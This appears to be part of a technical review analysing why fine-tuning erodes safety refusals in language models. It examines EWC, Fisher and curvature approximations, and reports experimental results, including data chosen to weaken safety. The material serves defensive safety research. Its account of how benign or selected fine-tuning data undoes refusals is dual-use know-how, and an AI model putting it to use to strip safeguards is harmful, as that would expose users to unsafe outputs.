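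As with orthogonal gradient descent, each added prompt can leave fewer directions for learning. Most layers of Llama-2-7B take in vectors with 4,096 entries, and 520 prompts of ten tokens supply 5,200 vectors. If those vectors were varied enough, they would span the whole space and leave no exact null space to project onto. The projector is useful only if the activations lie in a smaller subspace, or if the method treats directions with very little activation as unused. In the second case the guarantee is no longer exact, and outputs can change more as the size of the update grows.

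A safety constraint over all harmful requests may not be confined to a low-dimensional subspace. For example, suppose a linear model with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ receives inputs $(1,s)$, with $s$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. These inputs all point in nearly the same direction, but together they span the plane. If a method ignores the second direction and fine-tuning changes $w_2$ by $-10$, the output at $s=0.1$ falls by 1. If every output must be at least 0.4 and the weights start at $(1,0)$, $w_2$ alone can move by up to 6 either way without violating the constraint. But a null-space method needs a direction in which the weights can safely move any distance either way, and no such direction exists here.

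## Quadratic approximations around an old optimum

A null-space method either blocks movement in a direction or leaves it unrestricted. Curvature penalties are more gradual, because they grow faster in directions where the old loss rises steeply. They come from expanding the old loss around the old weights, and the usual version assumes that those weights are an optimum.

### Expanding the old loss

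Let $w_0$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $L$ the loss on the old task. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the old loss becomes

$$L(w_0+\Delta) = L(w_0) + \nabla L(w_0)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta + \text{remainder}.$$

The terms are a constant, a gradient term, a curvature term and an error. If the curvature changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance, the error is at most $\rho\|\Delta\|^3/6$. At an optimum the gradient is zero, so the introduction's estimate of forgetting is the curvature term, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$.

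Mirzadeh and colleagues bound this by $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the sharpest direction. With many weights, the move $\Delta$ is unlikely to line up with that direction, so the bound is usually loose. They concede that the approximation can be "arbitrarily bad" for large moves, but argue that the losses of overparameterised networks are nearly convex around their minima. On images of digits with shuffled pixels, training settings that favour wide minima reduced their measure of forgetting from 19.4 to 1.6.

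The expansion can also replace old data that the learner no longer has. Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, add it to the new task's loss and show that gradient descent on the sum also lowers the true total loss while the gradient of the sum is larger than the approximation error. Part of this error comes from a wrong estimate of $H$ and grows with the distance from the old weights. The rest comes from changing curvature and grows with the square of that distance. When the gradient is too small, the approximate loss and the true loss can slope in opposite directions.

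In their experiments, accuracy depended heavily on how $H$ was estimated. After 20 tasks of shuffled digits, average accuracy was 96.0% for a method that includes interactions between weights, 56.9% for one that treats each weight separately, and 52.6% for plain training.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The method that treats each weight separately is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which did poorly in the introduction's comparison of safety remedies. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Given data $A$ from the old task and $B$ from the new one, the probability of the weights satisfies

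$$\log p(w\mid A,B) = \log p(B\mid w) + \log p(w\mid A) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is minus the new task's loss. The second holds everything the learner needs to remember about the old data, but it is too complicated to store. The Laplace approximation replaces $p(w\mid A)$ with a Gaussian distribution centred on the old optimum $w_A$, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic. EWC therefore minimises

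$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_{A,i})^2,$$

where $F_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix on the old data and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task.

The Fisher matrix replaces the Hessian because it needs only first derivatives. Huszár (2017) points out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that this step assumes near-perfect predictions on the old task. Keeping only the diagonal is a further approximation. For a linear model with the single old input $(1,1)$, moving the weights by $(1,-1)$ leaves the old output unchanged, while moving them by $(1,1)$ raises it by 2. The full matrix penalizes only the second move, but the diagonal penalizes both equally. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) describes the general effect, which is that the diagonal restricts every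 direction, including the many that the full matrix leaves free.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that many settings of the weights perform equally well on the old task, so a solution to the new task probably lies near the old solution. This idea is close to that of an acceptable set, but their penalty measures distance from only one member of the set.

The Bayesian reading doesn't require this. If the old "data" is a constraint, then $p(w\mid A)$ is the prior restricted to the acceptable set, with probability zero elsewhere. If the prior is flat, $\log p(w\mid A)$ is constant inside the set and minus infinity outside. The Laplace approximation fails here because the curvature is zero at any interior point, so the penalty is zero too.

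### Three or more tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights the model had after that task. Huszár shows that this counts old data twice from the third task on.

Suppose a model with one weight learns three tasks in sequence, with losses $\tfrac12w^2$, $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w-4)^2$. The total loss is lowest at $w=2$. Training on the first task gives 0, and training on the second with a penalty for leaving 0 gives 1. On the third task, EWC penalises distance from both 0 and 1 and ends at 1.67. The weight 1 was already a compromise between the first two tasks, so the separate penalty around 0 counts the first task twice. Huszár uses a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the summed Fisher values as its strength. In this example it gives 2, which minimises the total loss.

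The double counting favours the earliest task, which a developer may not mind if that task is safety training. Huszár's correction can be worse for a constraint than the original penalties. If safety requires $w\le0.5$, training on the second task has already broken the constraint, and the corrected penalty is centred on the unsafe weight 1. The sum of the two original penalties is smallest at 0.5, which just satisfies the constraint.

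### When the gradient term remains

Yin and colleagues note that methods usually skip the gradient term because the gradient is small at the end of training. *PLATE* (2026) still assumes a small gradient for a "well-trained model", but *CrispEdit* (2026) points out that developers usually stop training language models before convergence. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) keeps the term in its general formula.

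The missing term matters for a constraint because its sign depends on which way a weight moves. Suppose the margin on some harmful request is 0.5 and changes one for one with a weight. Lowering the weight by 0.6 reduces the margin to $-0.1$ and breaks the constraint, while raising it by 0.6 increases the margin to 1.1. The EWC penalty is $0.18\,\lambda F$ in both cases. Fisher weighting failed for the same reason in Evron and colleagues' classification example.

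Expanding a loss that counts only violations, such as $\max(0,-m)$ for a margin $m$, doesn't help. This loss is zero throughout the acceptable set, so it and all its derivatives are zero at the starting weights, whether the margin there is 0.5 or 5. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that two smooth systems can agree in value and in every derivative up to any chosen order throughout a neighbourhood, yet give completely different probabilities of an event that happens after the weights leave it.

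The margin itself is the right thing to expand. If its gradient has length $g$ and its curvature is at most $\beta$ in any direction, the constraint on that input survives every move of length $d$ with

$$g\,d+\tfrac12\beta\,d^2\le m.$$

With $m=0.5$, $g=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, any move up to about 0.45 is safe. This condition doesn't require an old optimum, but it requires $m$, $g$ and $\beta$ for every input the constraint covers.

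*In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that the gradient term averages to zero over random changes to the weights when every change is as likely as its opposite, even though the gradient itself isn't zero. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, so the term doesn't average out, and a formula that works for random noise may fail for fine-tuning.

### A refusal loss with no minimum

No finite weights minimise the refusal loss $-\log p$. The one-weight model, with refusal probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, shows the error this causes in the quadratic expansion. The table compares two moves of equal size, both starting from $p=0.99$.

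| | Weight falls by 2.4 | Weight rises by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal probability afterwards | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| True change in loss | +0.095 | −0.009 |
| Gradient term | +0.024 | −0.024 |
| Curvature term | +0.028 | +0.028 |

The curvature term alone accounts for less than a third of the damage in the first column, and it predicts damage in the second, where the model improves. Even with the gradient term included, the estimate for the first column is only 0.052. The rest of the damage comes from the remainder of the expansion, which is large because the curvature grows as the refusal weakens.

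Training for longer doesn't make the gradient term negligible. In this model the slope is $-(1-p)$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$, so as $p$ approaches 1, both shrink towards zero at the same rate. For a change of one unit, the gradient term is at least twice the curvature term.

### Firm refusals get the least protection

The Fisher weight for a choice between refusing and answering is also $p(1-p)$, so the more firmly the model has learned a refusal, the less EWC penalises changes to it. The last two columns compare the EWC penalty (at $\lambda=1$) with the exact KL divergence when the refusal probability falls to 0.5.

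| Refusal probability | Fisher weight $p(1-p)$ | Empirical version $(1-p)^2$ | EWC penalty | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

A lower Fisher weight is partly justified, since a firm refusal has more margin to lose. But the Fisher weight falls much faster than the margin grows. Suppose the new data pull the parameter down with a constant slope of $0.01\lambda$. Training stops when the penalty's slope balances this pull, after the parameter has moved by $0.01/F$. If the model originally refused with probability 0.99, the parameter moves by 1.0 and the model still refuses with probability 0.97. If it originally refused with probability 0.999, the parameter moves by 10 and the probability of refusal drops to 0.04.

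*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers. EWC's importance scores for the final layer scale with $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability for a class and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so they nearly vanish when the model is confident and correct. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the logits when computing importance. With two classes, this swaps the probabilities. If the model originally gave the correct class probability $p$, the factor becomes $p^2$, which is 0.81 at $p=0.9$ and 0.998 at $p=0.999$.

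They tested the change on a model that learned four image-and-text tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on the second task, judging statements about pairs of photographs, fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC and from 72.8% to 66.5% with reversed scores. But reversing the scores breaks the penalty's link to curvature, so it no longer estimates forgetting. The penalty also still penalizes firmer and weaker refusals alike.

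Liu and Chang's formula is the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses only the correct answer for each training example. The exact Fisher matrix averages over every answer the model might give, and its weights vanish more slowly. On pairs of object classes, van de Ven measured a final accuracy of 84.9% when EWC used the exact matrix, 83.3% when it used the empirical one and 69.5% without EWC.

The most common implementations are even cruder because they average the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. *In-Cell Learning* reports a prediction that was off by a factor of 196 to 383, and attributes the error largely to averaging over 1,024 tokens before squaring, which can make the Fisher values about 1,000 times too small. Raising $\lambda$ can compensate for a uniform error, but no single $\lambda$ corrects the difference between firm and weak refusals.

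### How far the approximation reaches

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, checked the quadratic formula on language models with 60 million weights. They fine-tuned the models on code, put the actual weight change $\Delta$ into $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, and compared the result with the measured rise in pretraining loss. The formula usually overestimated this rise. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small, and less accurate with larger rates and longer pretraining.

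An overestimate is useful as an upper bound on the average pretraining loss. But the formula may not overestimate the damage to refusals, since it underestimated the damage in the one-weight model.

Graldi and colleagues found that forgetting in image classifiers correlates with curvature even when the weights move too far for the approximation to hold. Curvature may therefore help a developer choose between training methods even where it doesn't give a usable limit on forgetting.

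Su and Zhang's study is closer to the safety problem because it tracks a margin for each protected fact, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely alternative. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights using LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent. At several points in a reference run, they nudged the weights and measured how each margin changed. These measurements predicted the effects of new nudges, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998.

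Even so, five forecasts of forgetting based on the same responses failed. The approximation was accurate only for weight changes too small to cause forgetting. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest nudge tested.

They then bounded the probability that a margin comes close to zero. The bound depends on two quantities known before the test runs: $a$, how far the margin stays from the boundary during the reference run, and $R$, a limit on how much the margin could shift because its responses to nudges change along the way. The fact survived in all 44,976 combinations of a fact and a test run where $R$ was smaller than $a$. Only 31% of the eligible facts met this condition. Most of the others survived too, but the theory couldn't certify them.

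Su and Zhang noticed this pattern partway through the study, but they then tested the full bound in 43 new conditions, and it held in all of them. The bound certifies only facts with $R<a$.

The method has the right form for a constraint because it uses a margin and a boundary and doesn't need an old-task optimum. Applying it to refusals would require a list of harmful requests, the customer's data for the reference run, and measurements that typically take as much compute as 38 more fine-tuning runs. The results cover runs of 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, the responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps.

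### Replacing the old loss with KL divergence

A different choice of what to expand removes the need for an optimum. Let

$$K(w)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{w_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_w(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

be the average divergence from the model's own outputs before fine-tuning. It is zero at $w_0$ and never negative, so $w_0$ is a minimum and the gradient there is zero, wherever the developer stopped training. The introduction's approximation therefore applies:

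$$K(w_0+\Delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta.$$

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) derives this formula for continual learning. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that a penalty on $K$ doesn't require knowing the original training objective. This is useful for a safety-trained model, whose developer may have combined several objectives. *CrispEdit* obtains a similar formula for other losses with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss.

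The formula is EWC's penalty before the diagonal approximation. Here it estimates how much the outputs change rather than how much the loss rises, so it still penalises firmer refusals. In the one-weight model, the quadratic form is 0.028 whether the refusal probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90 or rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The exact divergence is 0.07 for the fall and 0.015 for the rise.

The quadratic form also keeps the vanishing weights, because $F$ hasn't changed. The exact divergence doesn't have this problem. In the one-weight model, its slope is $p-p_0$, where $p_0$ is the refusal probability before fine-tuning. Under the same pull of $0.01\lambda$, training therefore stops when the refusal probability has fallen by 0.01. A refusal probability of 0.99 falls to 0.98, and one of 0.999 falls to 0.989, whereas EWC let the latter fall to 0.04.

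To compute the exact divergence, the developer has to keep harmful prompts and the old model's outputs on them throughout fine-tuning. EWC's main practical advantage is that it needs only the old weights and one importance value per weight.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the formula. Many reinforcement learning methods include a KL penalty, but they compute it on the new task's prompts. In experiments with vision-language models, Luo, Wang and colleagues (*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, 2026) found that this penalty didn't reduce forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn. They argue that it can protect old behaviour only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones. LwF is a partial counterexample. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, it preserved most refusals by keeping the model close to the old one on the customer's prompts alone. A developer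 can't tell in advance from either result whether a particular customer's prompts are similar enough to harmful requests.

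## Curvature theories of safety loss in language models

Several groups have used the quadratic approximation to explain why safety training is fragile. The most ambitious theory comes from Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They argue that benign fine-tuning must damage safety when three geometric conditions hold, because the path of training bends towards the weights that safety depends on. They also claim that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The bending is real, but the fourth-power law does not follow from their theorems and fails in a model with two weights.

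### Safety as a likelihood

Springer and colleagues divide alignment into skills, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving accurate medical information. Each skill has a reference distribution $D$ of prompts paired with ideal replies. The model's utility for the skill is the average log-probability it gives those replies:

$$u(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log p_w(y\mid x).$$

This is the usual training loss on $D$ with the sign reversed. They then assume that the aligned model, with weights $w_0$, gives every reply the same probability as $D$ does. Under this assumption, the utility lost in fine-tuning equals the average KL divergence between the old and new models on the prompts in $D$. For a small weight change $\Delta$, this is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix computed on $D$.

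The exact match makes $w_0$ an optimum, so every change in the outputs on $D$ counts as a loss, even one that makes a refusal firmer.

An appendix replaces the exact match with a weaker assumption, that the loss of utility is at least $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta-C\|\Delta\|^3$ for some constant $C$. But this still requires the gradient of the utility to be zero at $w_0$. Otherwise, a short step along the gradient would raise utility in proportion to the step's length, while the assumption allows a gain of at most $C$ times the length cubed. The theory therefore still doesn't cover a reference distribution that always refuses, since no finite weights are optimal for it.

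### Why random updates would do little harm

Springer and colleagues begin with an argument that benign fine-tuning should be harmless. If an update of length $\eta$ points in a random direction in a model with $n$ weights, the expected loss of utility is about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If only $d$ directions matter for safety, about $d/n$ of the update's squared length lies along them. With 100 such directions and 3 billion weights, that is one part in 30 million.

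Real updates align with sharp directions far more than random updates do. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express forgetting as the loss expected from a random update multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, which is 1 for random directions. In networks that first learned to classify images, nearly 10% of the next task's update lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions, and forgetting was about a thousand times greater than a random update would cause. This alignment appeared even when the second task was judging the sentiment of text.

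Their explanation is that training on the first task leaves the weight matrices of a deep network close to low rank, meaning they respond strongly to only a few directions. The old task's curvature and the new task's gradients both depend on these matrices, so both concentrate in the same few directions. They prove a version of this for deep linear networks, assuming the old weights are a minimum. The effect disappears in a one-layer linear model.

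This evidence shows why the random-direction argument fails, but it suggests a simpler cause than the one Springer and colleagues propose, because the alignment was already strong in the first steps of the new task. They accept that when the first update overlaps with safety-sensitive directions, damage starts at once and grows with the square of training time, but their theory is about updates that avoid those directions at first.

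### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $w_0$, $H$ the Hessian of that loss, and $P$ the projection onto the $d$ sharpest directions of the safety Fisher matrix $F$. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The curvature of $F$ is at least $\lambda$ in each of the $d$ directions, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
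- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient almost avoids the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** The path bends towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}P\,Hg\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The vector $Hg$ gives the bending. With very small steps, after training time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate), the weights have moved by

$$\Delta(t)=-t\,g+\tfrac12t^2\,Hg+O(t^3).$$

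The first term is a straight line and the second is the start of a curve.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose that near the starting weights $(0,0)$ the fine-tuning loss is $w_1w_2-w_1$, and that the model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request are $4.6+w_2$. The loss gradient is $(w_2-1,\,w_1)$, which is $(-1,0)$ at the start, so training at first changes only $w_1$ and leaves the refusal alone. But as $w_1$ grows, the second entry of the gradient grows with it and pushes $w_2$ down. The exact path is

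$$w_1=\sinh t,\qquad w_2=1-\cosh t\approx-\tfrac12t^2.$$

The log-odds of refusal have fallen by 0.005 at $t=0.1$ and by 2.8 at $t=2$. A fall of 1.65 is enough to lower the refusal probability from 0.99 to a limit of 0.95, so a model that started at 0.99 is below that limit at $t=2$.

A defence that blocks only the first gradient's overlap with the sensitive directions would not prevent this. Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections give only temporary protection unless developers keep updating them. That criticism applies to a projection applied only at the start. A fixed projection applied at every step would hold $w_2$ at zero here, and GuardSpace's guarantee for its listed prompts does not depend on the updates being small.

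### Whether the fourth-power law follows

Two theorems lead to the law. The first states that a weight change $\Delta$ near $w_0$ costs at least

$$\tfrac12\|F^{1/2}P\Delta\|^2-O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

in utility. The second states that, under the condition, training moves the weights into the sensitive directions by at least

$$\|F^{1/2}P\Delta(t)\|\ge\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3).$$

Squaring the leading term gives $\gamma^2t^4/8$, and Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss of utility grows at least as fast as a constant times $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$ from the start of training.

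The trouble is the cubic error in the first theorem. The weights move a distance proportional to $t$, mostly in directions that don't affect safety, so the error is of order $t^3$. For small $t$, that is larger than $t^4$. If the distance is about $t$ and the error is at most $Ct^3$, the combined bound is

$$\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}-Ct^3,$$

which is positive only when $t$ exceeds $8C/\gamma^2$. The two-weight model has $\gamma^2=0.0099$. With $C=0.01$, the bound says nothing until $t$ is about 8, when $w_1$ is about 1,500 and the approximation has long stopped being valid. The proof in the appendix carries the $t^3$ term to its last line and then drops it.

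The law can also be false. Keep the same fine-tuning loss, but let the log-odds of refusal be

$$4.6+w_2+\tfrac12(w_1^2-w_2^2).$$

At the starting weights, the log-odds have the same value and gradient as before, so the Fisher matrix is the same and the model satisfies the condition with the same $\gamma$ and with $\varepsilon=0$. The path is also the same. But substituting $\sinh t$ and $1-\cosh t$ shows that the log-odds stay at exactly 4.6 along the whole path, because the curve in the model's output cancels the curve in the path. The weights move into the sensitive direction, but the refusal doesn't change.

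A second appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training. It subtracts a further $\rho t^2$ from the drift, where $\rho$ reflects how fast they rotate, and requires $\gamma>\rho$. However, the bound as written is positive only if $\gamma>2\rho$, and the $t^3$ error remains. The new requirement does exclude the example above if $\rho$ is calculated as in the proof.

It also points to a version of the law that holds. Take a single harmful request with log-odds $h$, and suppose the first gradient avoids it completely. The log-odds then change by about $\tfrac12At^2$, where

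$$A=\nabla h\cdot Hg+g^\top(\nabla^2h)\,g.$$

The first term comes from the bending path and the second from the curvature of the output. The KL divergence grows as $p(1-p)A^2t^4/8$, where $p$ is the refusal probability. The requirement $\gamma>\rho$ prevents the two terms from cancelling, so the fourth power is correct for one request. With any initial overlap, the damage starts with a $t^2$ term instead.

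The factor $\lambda$ in the published law is a separate mistake. The definition of $\gamma$ already contains $F^{1/2}$, so multiplying by $\lambda$ counts the safety curvature twice. In the first two-weight example, $\lambda$ and $\gamma^2$ are both 0.0099, and the divergence grows as $\gamma^2t^4/8$, or $0.0012\,t^4$. Including $\lambda$ would make the predicted divergence about 100 times too small. The appendix proof correctly ends with $\gamma^2t^4$. The error matters mainly when using the formula to compare the risk in two models.

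The law does not predict whether refusal strengthens or weakens. If the fine-tuning loss were $-w_1w_2-w_1$ and the log-odds were again $4.6+w_2$, the path would bend the other way and the model would refuse more firmly. The condition would still hold, because it depends only on the length of a vector, and the theory would classify the change as lost alignment. For a constraint, whether the bending does harm depends on the sign of $A$.

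### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
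| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K), 100 examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky advice about money | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad advice about health | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
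| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

The paper reports that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the benign LoRA runs on Llama lowered it slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10. Fine-tuning Qwen on 100 mathematics problems increased harmfulness nearly as much as fine-tuning it on some of the bad advice.

To test the first part of their condition, they computed gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed them by random projection and formed a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. The curvatures fell off steeply after the first few directions. This gives some support to low-rank sensitivity, but if each reply contributes one gradient, each Fisher matrix can have at most 100 nonzero curvatures, whatever the model. A much larger sample of prompts would test this better.

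They then computed an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, using the actual weight change from fine-tuning as $\Delta$. When they trained all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the harmful data and the two kinds of bad advice than for the benign data. It was not clearly higher for the Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety, although these raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. Those are the only examples in the middle group with harmless answers, so the score failed in the case closest to the puzzle of benign fine-tuning.

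With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning less relevant, or strengthens the curvature coupling. Because LoRA is common, this seriously limits the score's use as a warning to developers. Calculating the score also requires the weight change, so a developer can do it before testing the model's safety but not before fine-tuning the model.

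The experiments don't test the central claim. The overlap score could be high without any bending, because the first gradient may already have overlapped with the safety directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling $\gamma$, saying that second-order analysis takes too much computation. They also report harmfulness only at the end of training, so there is no curve to compare with $t^4$. Computing the whole Hessian would be impractical for these models, but the condition needs only the vector $Hg$, which could be estimated by comparing the gradients before and after one very small step.

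### The Fisher ellipsoid

The same quadratic form gave much better predictions in another study. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, use $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ to define a set of safe updates,

$$\{\Delta:\ \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta\le\epsilon\},$$

which is an ellipsoid around the old weights, narrow where the curvature is high and wide where it is low. They derive a formula for the "alignment tax", the task performance a developer gives up by staying inside the ellipsoid, and a quadratic law for damage over a sequence of updates. On 30 tasks with Llama-3-8B, predicted and actual degradation agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit.

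This is strong evidence that the formula can rank tasks by their average effect, but weaker evidence about refusals. Su and Zhang also found that local predictions correlated almost perfectly with measured changes, but only for weight changes too small to cause forgetting. And an average can fit well across tasks while single requests fail.

The ellipsoid is closer to an acceptable set than what most of the theory uses, because it allows many settings of the weights, but it has the wrong shape for a constraint. If the model refuses one request with probability 0.99 and the required minimum is 0.95, the log-odds of refusal can fall by 1.65, so the right limit is $\epsilon=0.0135$. With that limit, the ellipsoid also prevents the log-odds from rising by more than 1.65, which the constraint allows.

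With more requests, the ellipsoid becomes too permissive. Suppose there are 100 such requests, each depending on its own weight. Averaging over them divides each curvature by 100, so with the same $\epsilon$, one request's log-odds can fall by 16.5 if the others don't change. The model would then answer that request almost every time. To protect each request, the developer would have to divide $\epsilon$ by 100, which would also limit the combined change in all the others.

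### Curvature within a single step

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* looks at the effect from the other side, asking why further pretraining so easily reverses what a model learned in fine-tuning. The experiments use Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. The researchers mixed pretraining text into the fine-tuning data in different proportions, then went back to training on pretraining text alone. They split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into two terms. If the step moves the weights by $-\eta g'$, where $g'$ is the pretraining gradient, these are

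$$-\eta\,\nabla L\cdot g'\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\eta^2\,g'^\top(\nabla^2L)\,g',$$

with $L$ the loss on the fine-tuning data.

The second term, curvature, mattered more when the fine-tuning data had been more concentrated, because the loss had become sharper along the direction of the later steps. Curvature could therefore erase the learned behavior even when the two gradients didn't conflict. This supports the advice to mix ordinary text into safety training, at least for a model this small.

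The study presents its result as support for theories of curvature-driven forgetting, but its mechanism differs from the one Springer and colleagues describe. Their bending comes from the curvature of the new loss and occurs even with infinitely small steps, whereas the second term above comes from the curvature of the old loss and depends on the learning rate. Halving $\eta$ divides the term by four at each step, but the same training time takes twice as many steps, so the total halves. If this were the main cause of lost refusals, a lower learning rate would prevent most of the damage even with the same amount of training.

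The decomposition keeps the gradient term, so it does not require an optimum. It also starts again at every step, so each step has to be small, but the total change can be large.

### Flat after alignment, sharp after fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training and measured curvature on 100 harmful prompts, with refusals as the target answers. The extra training reduced the largest curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. This is nearly the opposite of the sharp safety directions an aligned model should have if high curvature makes safety fragile. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples then reduced the largest curvature further in the middle layers but raised it again near the output, by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer. In a comparable model trained on science questions, it rose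 there by a factor of only 1.2.

The table gives the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts. With the settings used, training all the weights on 100 examples takes 25 steps.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100, LoRA | 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
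| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

A flat region that collapses after 25 steps is hard to explain with any theory that calculates the damage from the curvature at the aligned weights. Guo and colleagues use the empirical Fisher matrix, which in the one-weight model falls by a factor of 100 when the refusal probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The flattening may therefore show mainly that the model had learned its refusals well, in which case the quadratic formula would underestimate the damage from a large change.

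The later sharpening has a similar explanation. In the one-weight model, a fall in refusal probability from 0.99 to 0.967 raises the empirical Fisher value 11-fold. Guo and colleagues measured the curvature after fine-tuning had already weakened the refusals, so the sharpening could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. This doesn't explain why the curvature rose only near the output and kept falling in the middle layers. That pattern is better evidence for their view that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

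They also copied internal activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one while it processed the same harmful prompts. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin, which is the score of the best refusing first token minus that of the best complying one. This result is not very informative, because the last layer's activation almost completely determines the first token. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it implies that the later layers contributed to the failure.

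Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and fifty did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Choosing the Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety helped only partly, and unsafe rates were still between 53% and 71%. Fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

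Guo and colleagues don't need to assume an optimum in their derivation because they measure divergence from the aligned model's outputs. They still need a fixed set of safety prompts and a small change in the weights. They don't test whether the training path bends, either in their measurements or in their derivation.

### Sudden failure and the safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", a region around a model's weights within which safety stays nearly constant and outside which it drops abruptly. This seems at first to contradict all of these smooth formulas. They scaled the random perturbation of each layer to the size of its weights and found that the models broke down completely once the perturbation exceeded half that size. Larger models had wider basins.

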